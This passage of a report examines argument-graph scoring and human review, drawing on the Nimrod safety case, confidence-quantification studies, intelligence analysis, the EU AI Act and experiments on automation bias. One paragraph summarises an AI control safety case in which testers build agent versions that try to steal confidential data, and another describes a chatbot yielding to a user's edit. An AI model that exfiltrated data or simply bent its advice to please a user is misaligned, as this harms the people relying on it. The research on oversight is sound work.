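A general warning to distrust structural scores could have the same drawback. Cunningham and colleagues use such scores to compare a parliamentary debate with a summary of it. A proposal that scores well in the summary but badly in the debate gives readers good reason to suspect the summary. A reader who had learned to ignore all scores would miss the discrepancy.

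## Human review in safety, intelligence and legal work

Unlike a scoring formula, a reviewer who knows the subject can find a recent study, raise an objection nobody else has raised, or point out that the debate is about the wrong question. But a reviewer can also sign off on an argument without reading it. Engineers, intelligence analysts and lawyers worked with structured arguments long before language models could write them, and they have seen both careful review and empty sign-offs.

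### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The top claim might be that an aircraft is safe to fly. Claims that engineers have dealt with each hazard support it, and test results, inspections and maintenance records support those claims. Engineers often draw the case as a diagram, which looks much like an argument graph made up almost entirely of supports. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, the approach became widespread in Britain after 1974, when a new law set general safety goals instead of detailed rules.

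On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after mid-air refuelling and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had collected in a compartment in the lower fuselage, where a duct carrying very hot air ignited it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

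The Nimrod did have a safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence produced it between 2001 and 2005. The Military Aviation Authority's manual compares several of its statements with the facts:

| In the safety case | In the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely throughout flights |
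| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the duct had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was about one leak a fortnight |

This argument would have had a high structural score, though nobody computed one. If the claim that the fire risk was under control starts at 0.5, and each of the four statements supports it at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of 0.97. The argument had no recorded attacks to lower that strength.

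The safety case also left out what was probably the source of the fuel. During air-to-air refuelling, a valve just ahead of the compartment could release fuel, which ran back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped in through the joints. Crews had seen this happen on earlier flights.

Finding these mistakes took no special skill in logic. Aircrew knew when the duct was hot, mechanics knew how often the couplings leaked, and anyone who looked inside the compartment could have seen that it had no fire extinguisher. But the operators at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, didn't know the original safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

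Three organisations had a chance to stop the process. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the hot duct hazard, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The project team signed off the reports without reading them carefully and later classified the duct hazard as "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

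Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. This made the safety case a paperwork exercise whose conclusion everybody already knew.

### Computing confidence in a safety case

Some researchers have tried to help reviewers by calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such methods for NASA. They reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed them to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found an implausible result for nine of the twelve methods. Two of the others had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for such changes.

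One of their test arguments concerns a system with 21 hazards. Mathematical verification supports the claim that engineers have eliminated each of the first 20, and other tests cover the last. The method computes how sufficient the evidence is for the claim that the whole system is safe:

| Version of the argument | Sufficiency |
|---|---|
| All the evidence is fairly good | 0.801 |
| The evidence on hazard 20 turns out to be very bad | 0.765 |
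| The same, but with the first 19 hazards listed as one | 0.079 |

Bad evidence on one hazard barely changes the result, even though one uncontrolled hazard can destroy an aircraft. Combining 19 hazards under one heading changes the result enormously without changing the system or the evidence about it. Counting one argument several times causes a similar problem in an argument graph.

Another method calculated 89.996% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst was 99.9% sure that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered that 99.9% to 0.1%, the result fell only to 86.404%. So even an analyst who was almost certain that the list was incomplete would get a result of 86% confidence that the system was safe.

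A third method rates a list of hazards on whether its author and checker were independent, whether they attended the right workshops, and whether there is information about their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers whom everyone knows to be incompetent, but who work independently and attend every workshop. Their record of failure counts as information about their competence, so the method could give their list a very high rating.

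The evidence for the methods was weak. For one of them, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments, but this was an opinion they gave after a presentation. For another, 31 master's students judged short arguments, and the researchers used the same answers to set up the method and to test it. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should use these methods to decide whether a critical system may operate until someone has shown that the results are trustworthy. They don't conclude that the underlying mathematics is wrong.

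Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that the problem is the order of the steps. In their approach, Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check whether the argument is logically sound and whether its evidence justifies its claims. They then search for defeaters, reasons to doubt any part of the argument, and resolve each one or show that the remaining risk is negligible. They estimate probabilities only after completing these steps. An argument with a badly inadequate list of hazards would fail the first check, so reviewers would never estimate a probability for it.

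This is a good answer to Graydon and Holloway's examples, but it relies on reviewers to do the difficult work of noticing weak claims first. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their own formulas, like most others, aren't very sensitive to one weak claim among many strong ones. The Nimrod's reviewers would have had to read the reports to notice such a claim.

In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model isn't capable enough to be dangerous in cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on their confidence, though trying to do so helped them improve the argument. They also proposed having a panel of language models estimate the probabilities of the argument's lowest-level claims. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models could make the same mistakes as each other,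 as judge models do.

*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) relies more on measurement. In its example, a company wants to show that an AI agent won't steal confidential data. A team of testers builds versions of the agent that try to steal it, and the company uses how often these versions succeed to estimate the risk. Reviewers still have to judge whether the testers tried hard enough and whether the safeguards will work as well in real use as in testing. A security expert can investigate these specific questions, so they are more useful than a request to rate the whole argument.

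### Likelihood and confidence

Refusing to use numbers can also be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, in which military advisers gave the plan a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote that phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but readers could easily take "fair chance" as encouragement.

US intelligence agencies now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which links words to probabilities. For example, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from confidence in the judgement, which depends on its basis, such as the quality of the sources. Analysts may not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them.

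Analysts need to state both how likely an event is and how confident they are in that estimate. An analyst can give heads a 50% likelihood with high confidence because she knows a lot about coins. She might also give 50% to a coup in a country she knows almost nothing about, but with low confidence. Learning more could change the second estimate a great deal but would hardly change the first.

The Nimrod claim's 0.97 is neither a likelihood nor a level of confidence in this sense. A reviewer can supply both, for example by writing that a fire is unlikely and, in a separate sentence, that her confidence is low because nobody has inspected the compartment.

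### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies also have a method that resembles structural scoring, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, designed it to stop analysts from collecting evidence for their favourite theory and ignoring the rest. It works like this:

1. List all the plausible hypotheses and all the relevant evidence.
2. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence.
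3. Mark in each cell whether the evidence is consistent or inconsistent with the hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few doubtful items, and list future events that would confirm or undermine it.

The fifth step of ACH is close to what GRASP does in practice, since GRASP's rankings mostly follow the total attack on each argument. ACH therefore gives some idea of what happens when trained people use a rule that favours whatever has the least against it.

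*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a test of the method, known as ACH, with 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation. Half, chosen at random, had half a day of ACH training and then used the method, while the others worked in any way they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how common each tribe was, twelve of the man's characteristics, and how common each characteristic was in every tribe.

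Unlike most intelligence problems, this one has a calculable answer if one treats the twelve facts as independent:

| Tribe | Share of the population | Probability given the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

The correct answer was that the man was most likely a Conda. Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH chose it, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group.

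ACH did improve some parts of the work. Twenty analysts in the ACH group considered how well each fact distinguished the tribes, compared with eight in the other group. Fifteen checked how sensitive their conclusions were to changes in assumptions, compared with one in the other group. But only three analysts in the ACH group used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 in the other group.

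This omission matters because the twelve facts fit an Acanda about as well as a Conda. The Conda are the better answer because there are six times as many of them. ACH has no step for such background information. An argument graph includes it only if somebody adds it as an argument or a base score.

The analysts also didn't follow the method closely. Only five of the 25 chose a hypothesis based solely on the evidence against each one, as ACH requires, and nine reached final conclusions that didn't match their own tables. The experiment therefore tested ACH as people use it after a short course. Everyone also received the four hypotheses, so the experiment couldn't show whether ACH helps analysts think of possibilities they would otherwise miss, which may be its main benefit.

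*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that analysts gave in the same experiment. The ACH group was slightly less accurate than the other group. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts cut the error by 61%. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) used less reliable evidence, as real analysts have to, and again found no advantage for ACH.

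Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier study of 24 people in which analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did reduce bias towards an initial hypothesis, but only among those with no experience of analysis. Overall, the experiments give little reason to think that a structured table makes an expert's conclusion more accurate.

### What EU law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Suppliers must also provide instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limitations. For a tool that scores legal arguments, they would presumably have to explain that a score of 0.8 doesn't mean the argument has an 80% chance of being right.

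Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively. The system's design must enable the people in charge of it to:

- understand its capabilities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

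Being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, so this part of Article 14 is fairly weak. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. In general, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have verified it separately.

These articles apply only to high-risk systems, which include AI that helps courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, except for minor tasks such as purely preparatory ones. High-risk systems also include tools that help police judge the reliability of evidence. The rules usually wouldn't cover a private law firm that scores its own arguments before a trial. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't have applied to a tool for scoring the Nimrod's safety case.

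Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The new date for the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, including those in courts and policing, is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. In December 2026, neither article therefore applies yet to a scoring tool used by a court in the EU.

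### What a useful review needs

The reviewer has to know the subject. An expert in argumentation could have studied the Nimrod diagram without learning that the duct was hot in flight, whereas a flight engineer would have known at once. But a wrong suggestion can still mislead an expert. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans after seeing ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

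A reviewer also needs enough time. Graydon and Holloway point out that a full safety argument may cite thousands of pieces of evidence. Spending ten minutes on each of 2,000 items would take her 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. If her organisation gives her only an afternoon, she can't check most of them. Time alone isn't enough, though. The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

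A reviewer who sees only the graph can check whether the arrows make sense but not whether the statements are true. For that she needs the studies, maintenance records or witness statements behind them, and sometimes she needs to inspect the aircraft. The fact-checking procedure for single arguments also requires access to the evidence. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, most people opened the evidence when it was on the same page as the verdict.

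A reviewer who finds a serious problem must also be able to stop the decision. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching because the cold could damage the rubber seals. They had the knowledge and data but lacked the authority to stop the launch. Their managers overruled them, and the seals failed.

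Finally, the evidence is mixed on whether the reviewer should write down her own judgement before she sees the score, though this seems a sensible way to stop the score from influencing it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with AI help. Those who first recorded their own findings agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording their findings first didn't make them slower.

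Recording an early judgement helps a reviewer stay independent, but it may make her stubborn. I still think she should record one before seeing a structural score, because the score is such weak evidence about truth that she loses little by ignoring a correct one. Somebody else can also compare her early judgement with the final decision.

### When review becomes a formality

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that such reviews work. Green examined 41 policies and argues that people generally can't do the supervising the policies require. Human oversight can then make matters worse because a bad system may look safe. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show that any proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

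The Nimrod case supports this objection. Each organisation could be reassured by the others' involvement, so an adviser who signed without reading may have been worse than no adviser. In a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety" and criticised a culture that rewarded conformity over awkward questions. He had proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and keeping them short and easy to understand. With the new name, reviewers would at least know to look for dangers instead of confirming that there are none.

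An organisation can test whether its reviewers are really checking arguments by planting errors. This is a better test than the approval rate, which may be high simply because the arguments are good. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage and records whether the screeners notice. Similarly, someone could give reviewers an argument graph with a false statement about a fire extinguisher, and remove the statement before anyone acts on the graph. If most reviewers approve the graph, their approval is weak evidence that an argument is correct.

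Planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought to plant, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. A missing objection is also harder to plant than a false statement. But the test would catch a reviewer who never opens the report, which was the failure at QinetiQ. If an organisation can't afford reviews that pass such a test, saying that nobody has checked the argument would be more honest than adding another signature.

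## Inspectable graphs and other design measures

A structural score is easier to question if the tool also displays the graph behind it. An inspectable graph lets a user see which attacks and defences produced a score, change one of them, and recompute the score. A user who sees only the score can doubt it but has no way to correct it. In the milk dispute, for example, a user who has looked for last winter's study and found nothing can lower the score of the remark about it from 0.5 to 0.05, and DF-QuAD then lowers the claim's score from 0.55 to 0.415.

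### Tools that let users change the graph

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application for the claim-checking system ArgLLM. The user enters a claim, such as that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030, and the application draws the language model's arguments as boxes joined by red and green arrows. Each argument has a slider for its base score and buttons for adding supporting or attacking arguments. Users can also upload PDFs for the model to use, or type information into a chat window, which the application turns into new arguments.

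The designers limit the graph to two layers below the claim to avoid overloading people. But the settings allow up to four supporters and four attackers per argument, so two full layers contain 72 arguments.

*IntelliProof* (Eskandari Miandoab, Kowalyshyn and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar tool for argumentative essays. The user enters the essay's claims, labels each one as fact, policy or value, and attaches evidence from documents. GPT-4o rates how well the evidence supports each claim and how strongly the claims support or attack one another. It explains its ratings, and the user can overrule them.

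IntelliProof combines these ratings into a "claim credibility score". Its formula averages the evidence ratings but adds up the effects of the arrows. Entering the same supporting claim three times can therefore raise the score, although attaching a claim's only document three times does not.

*GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool for experts who reason about large collections of documents. A language model proposes arguments and finds evidence, and the experts decide which proposals to add to the graph. In *Glassbox*, Nowak, Bickov and colleagues (2026) add graphs to an ordinary chatbot. When the user changes a graph, the program recomputes it immediately, and the chatbot must then accept the change or explain why it disagrees.

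### What contestability guarantees

Contestability means that a user can change an input and see the result change accordingly. Freedman and colleagues state this as two mathematical properties and prove that DF-QuAD has both. They call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. The remark about last winter's study is a pro argument because it attacks an attacker, which makes two attacks. The properties are:

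- Base score contestability: raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never raises it.
- Argument relation contestability: adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never raises it.

These guarantees are useful because a chatbot asked to reconsider may ignore the correction or change its answer for some other reason.

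However, "never lowers" allows for no change at all. If one attacker of a claim already has a strength of 1, DF-QuAD's combined attack is 1 whatever else attacks the claim, so a user who adds another good objection will see no change in the score. Freedman and colleagues note that quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version, in which the score does change.

The proof also assumes that each argument has only one path to the claim. Suppose the milk claim has a base score of 0.5, and its only attacker is the argument that there are no studies, which has a base score of 0.9. The claim then scores 0.05. Now somebody says that a study found no benefit. This attacks both the claim and the argument that there are no studies. If the new argument has a base score of 0.4, it raises the claim's score to 0.14 even though it is evidence against the claim, whereas a base score of 1 would lower the claim's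 score to 0.

The most important limit is that a false correction changes the score as reliably as a true one. A milk enthusiast who hasn't looked for the study can raise the remark's score from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises the claim's score to 0.67. Both properties hold for this edit and for the edit by the user who searched and found nothing.

In an example from Freedman and colleagues, ArgLLM wrongly labels a true claim "False". A user notices a fallacy in the attacking argument and lowers that argument's base score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changes the verdict to "True". We know this was an improvement because the claim came from a dataset with known answers.

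A demonstration by Nowak and colleagues has no such answer. A researcher asks a chatbot whether to accept her fourth request this month to review a paper, and its graph rates accepting at 40%. She raises the argument about her capacity from 0.60 to 0.90, and the rating rises to 52%. After she submits the change with a note, the chatbot drops an objection about her other commitments, and the rating reaches 63%. Nowak and colleagues describe this as correcting one assumption, but it could also be an overworked person talking herself into more work.

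Corrections have larger effects when many decisions use the same graph. The glioblastoma system applies the same graphs to all patients. Dejl and colleagues slightly adjusted the base scores in the graph for one radiotherapy option and clarified the descriptions of two facts about surgery. This fixed the recommendations for one patient and substantially improved the system's results overall. They could measure the improvement because they knew which treatments were correct. Without such a check, a doctor's mistaken edit could spread to every patient.

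### Finding out what produced a score

In a large graph, users need help finding the arguments worth checking. Attribution methods calculate how much each argument or arrow contributes to a score. Freedman and colleagues suggest users could then check only the most significant parts.

The simplest method removes one argument at a time and records how the claim's score changes. Another uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing a shared result that comes from game theory. It adds the arguments one by one in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. For the milk claim, which starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.55, the two methods give:

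| Argument | Effect found by removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional remedy | +0.20 | +0.200 |
| Missing studies | −0.15 | −0.225 |
| Winter study | +0.15 | +0.075 |
| Total | +0.20 | +0.050 |

Removal ranks the traditional remedy as the most important argument, while the Shapley value ranks the missing studies first. Shapley values have the advantage of adding up to the actual change of 0.05. Removal is more practical because it shows what would happen if a given argument turned out to be worthless. A tool should therefore show users which method it uses.

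Attribution explains the current score, but a user who disagrees with it may want to know what would change it. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* offers a way to find out. The user chooses how certain arguments should rank and which base scores may change. The program then looks for changes, preferably small ones, that produce this ranking. For example, someone who was refused a loan could ask which changes would rank "accept" above "reject".

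To try this on the milk graph, add a rival claim that honey is better for a cough. It has a base score of 0.5 and no arrows, so it stays at 0.5 and ranks below milk at 0.55. Any one of these changes would put honey first:

| Argument to change | Present base score | New base score | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional remedy | 0.40 | just below 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Winter study | 0.50 | just below 0.33 | 0.17 |
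| Missing studies | 0.60 | just above 0.80 | 0.20 |

If only these three base scores may change, the first row is the smallest change that works, even counting combinations. But the smallest change isn't necessarily the best justified. If nobody can find last winter's study, the user should lower that remark's base score, whether or not honey then wins. The table also makes it easy for someone who wants honey to win, regardless of the reasons, to choose scores that produce that result.

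Sometimes no such explanation exists. If no path of arrows leads from the adjustable arguments to either option, changing those arguments' scores can't affect the order of the options. Under DF-QuAD, two options with exactly the same attackers and supporters can't swap places either, unless the user may change the options' own base scores. Knowing this can keep the user from wasting time arguing about the adjustable scores.

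The researchers tested their search program on random artificial graphs with up to 104 arguments. It almost always found a solution when it could change every base score, but often didn't reach the desired order when it could change only some of them. A failed search doesn't prove that no solution exists.

### What inspection cannot show

Users can't inspect an argument that is missing from the graph. Attribution methods can't assign it a share of the score, and a strength-change explanation can't include adding it, because the method only adjusts existing base scores.

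A false statement that nobody attacked, such as the uncle's remark about Swiss hospitals, looks the same in the graph as a true one. To find the error, a user would have to check the facts outside the graph.

Some tools try to fill these gaps automatically. IntelliProof looks for unstated assumptions that would strengthen the link between two claims, and it compares the essay with a collection of known fallacies. In Glassbox, a panel of language models checks each graph for problems such as missing connections and incomplete arguments. In the example about reviewing papers, two of three models rejected the first draft because its two supporting arguments weren't connected to the claim. The panel is useful for proofreading, but Nowak and colleagues haven't yet compared its judgements with people's, and its models can miss the same objections as the chatbot that drew the graph.

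A graph written by a language model may also not show how the model reached its answer. Nowak and colleagues say that their graphs represent the model's stated reasoning, not its internal computation. The researcher in their example could correct every argument about her workload without changing what actually led the model to advise against the review.

Even a complete and accurate graph can be too large to inspect. For a GRASP debate with 40 arguments, the judge model produces 40 × 39 = 1,560 ratings. A user who spent 20 seconds on each would need more than eight and a half hours.

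Attribution can help her decide where to start, but it won't show her an attack that the judge model overlooked and rated 0, because that attack contributes nothing to the score. It would be better to check a random sample as well. If she checks 60 of the 1,560 ratings at random and finds them all right, she can be about 95% confident that no more than 5% of the total are wrong. That still allows for 78 wrong ratings, and a single one can reverse the order of two arguments.

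### How people do with graphs

The most informative experiment on whether people understand such graphs is in *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). For each of 15 puzzles, 204 people gave an answer, saw a language model's reasoning, and then gave a final answer. The reasoning led to a wrong answer for five of the puzzles. Some people saw the reasoning as text, and others saw the same content as a graph of supports and objections.

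Half of the experiment used verbal puzzles, such as working out from a timetable of someone's day when she could have gone to the park. The other half used visual puzzles, in which people had to complete a pattern of shapes. The effects went in opposite directions:

| Effect of a graph compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the AI's wrong answer with the correct one | up 13 points | down 23 points |
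| How satisfied people were | lower | higher |

In the verbal puzzles, people who saw graphs also followed wrong reasoning less often, by 14 percentage points overall and 20 on the hard questions. In the visual puzzles, they rejected correct reasoning more often, by 19 points. They also spent less time on each question, 28 seconds compared with 37, but rated the graphs more helpful than people rated the text. User satisfaction would therefore be a poor way to choose between designs.

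The first column is encouraging for argument graphs, because milk disputes and court cases are verbal. But the puzzles contained every fact people needed. Someone who doubted a box in the graph could check it against the timetable, whereas in the milk dispute they would need a study that nobody has found. Wang and colleagues point out that real questions often involve ambiguity and conflicts of values, which don't break down into neat steps.

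The benefit in the verbal puzzles also seemed to come mainly from people who enjoy thinking hard. In early interviews, several participants found large graphs overwhelming, and one suggested a limit of three or four layers with three to five boxes in each. That would be at most 20 boxes, half as many as in one of GRASP's larger debates.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 people to look for errors in solutions to school maths problems. People detected 73.5% of the errors with plain text and 85.6% with an interactive graph, and they were slightly faster with the graph. With text that had highlights and buttons for moving through the steps, they detected 80.6%, so more than half of the gain probably came from these features rather than the graph. The graph's arrows represented steps in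 a calculation, not attacks or supports, and arithmetic errors are easier to confirm than false claims about coughs.

Both experiments displayed the graph automatically, so they don't show how many users would click to open it. Participants also couldn't edit the graphs, so we don't know whether people's edits would make them better or worse. *GroundWork* includes a study with four experts, who could reason quite differently even with similar argument structures, but four people are too few to show whether their corrections were right. Freedman and colleagues planned to evaluate ArgLLM with people, and Nowak and colleagues plan to test whether their graphs help people find planted errors.

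### Names, separate fields and ranges

Simpler changes to the screen may prevent some misunderstandings before anybody opens a graph. The easiest is to name the score for what it measures. ArgLLM-App calls its final number "confidence" and IntelliProof uses "credibility", but either word could suggest that a high-scoring claim is probably true. A label such as "Holds up against the objections recorded here" is longer, but it makes the score's limit clear and gives readers a reason to ask which objections are missing.

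A second change is to show facts and values in separate fields. IntelliProof already asks users to label claims as fact, policy or value, though each claim then gets a single credibility score. The argument about blockchain voting could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Structural rank | First of 40 according to four of six judges |
| Pilot programmes exist | Supported |
| They handle complex voting rules | Not enough evidence |
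| The platforms are secure | Contradicted |
| Value assumption | Young people's votes should count for more |

Readers would find it hard to mistake the first row of this table for a recommendation. Filling in the fields takes work, since somebody has to check the facts and write down the value assumption. If nobody has done so, the field should contain "not checked" rather than be left blank, because readers might assume a blank field means there was nothing to report.

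Ranges can show users how much a score depends on doubtful ratings and keep them from trusting its third decimal place. In GRASP's four-argument example, the milk claim scored 0.839 because a judge model rated the honey objection's attack at 0.3. If reasonable ratings for this attack run from 0.2 to 0.6, the milk claim scores between 0.73 and 0.89, and the argument about missing studies scores between 0.60 and 0.80.

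But a range covers only the doubts somebody entered. If the judge models share a mistake, the range will be misleadingly narrow. A range also doesn't give the probability that the claim is true, even if it looks like a margin of error.

When a small change in the evidence could reverse the order of two arguments, a tool can withhold its verdict. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) argues that a ranking shouldn't change drastically when the evidence changes slightly, and says it is unclear whether existing scoring rules meet this condition. A tool could test each ranking separately. If some judge models rated the honey objection's attack below the tipping point of about 0.51 and others rated it above, the tool could report "too close to call" for the milk claim and the missing-studies argument. It should still display the graph so the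 user can see which rating to examine.

The right cut-off depends on the use. A tool that withheld most of its verdicts would annoy somebody choosing a cough remedy, but a doctor choosing a cancer treatment would probably rather be told that the options are tied than be given an arbitrary winner. Yin and colleagues would go further by having the system present several options with the evidence for and against each, and leaving the decision to a person.

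HowTruthful, a website for mapping arguments, leaves all judgments of truth to people. Each statement has its own page, which lists the points for and against it. An AI agent can turn a long text into such pages, but the user rates each statement from 1 to 5. Every rating starts at 3, "debatable". The user follows the points down to statements she can judge, rates those, and works back up to the main claim. The "Con" heading stays on the page even when it is empty, to remind the user to look for objections.

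This avoids a computed score that looks like a verdict, and the empty heading is a clever way to handle missing arguments. But a person can rate a false statement 5, and her mistake will then carry over to the pages above it. The site's developer deliberately left out automatic truth ratings, so it is at least clear whose opinion a rating is.

### Answering first and hearing the other side

Asking users for their own judgement before they see a score is a common way to keep them independent. Results in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) suggest that it isn't enough. In the experiments, laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Everyone answered first, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. Doctors who trusted the AI highly still accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their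 trust was lower. Because everyone answered first, the experiments can't show how much this step helped.

When users rated their trust in the AI above 8 out of 10, it added one or two reasons why its suggestion might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10% to 23%, and final answers became more accurate. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance.

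Showing the reasons every time worked less well. In one setting, where the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse when they always saw counter-reasons than when they saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may stop examining a warning that always appears. People might also stop examining a permanent notice such as "this score may be wrong".

Applying this to argument graphs would take some work. The participants learned the right answer after every question, feedback that few people who score policy arguments ever get. They then reported how much they trusted the AI, and the researchers couldn't estimate trust accurately from behaviour alone. The groups were also fairly small, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each.

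A simpler version would show the strongest objection next to every high score. An argument graph makes this easy, but only for objections it already contains, and those have already lowered the score. The user of the milk graph would gain more from a new objection, for example that most coughs clear up by themselves. A tool could ask a language model for new objections, or ask the user to write one before showing the score.

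Misra and colleagues propose a different kind of warning, which would flag arguments whose appeal goes well beyond their structural support. A discussion platform could use one model to identify the arguments people are likely to find convincing and GRASP to rank them by structure. It would flag a charming speech about warm milk, for example, if nobody had answered several strong objections to it.

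The proposal uses the difference between structure and persuasion well, but Misra and colleagues haven't tested it on users. It wouldn't flag the uncle's remark about Swiss hospitals, which is appealing but has no attackers. It could also flag a true claim that has powerful opponents, as the link between smoking and lung cancer once did.
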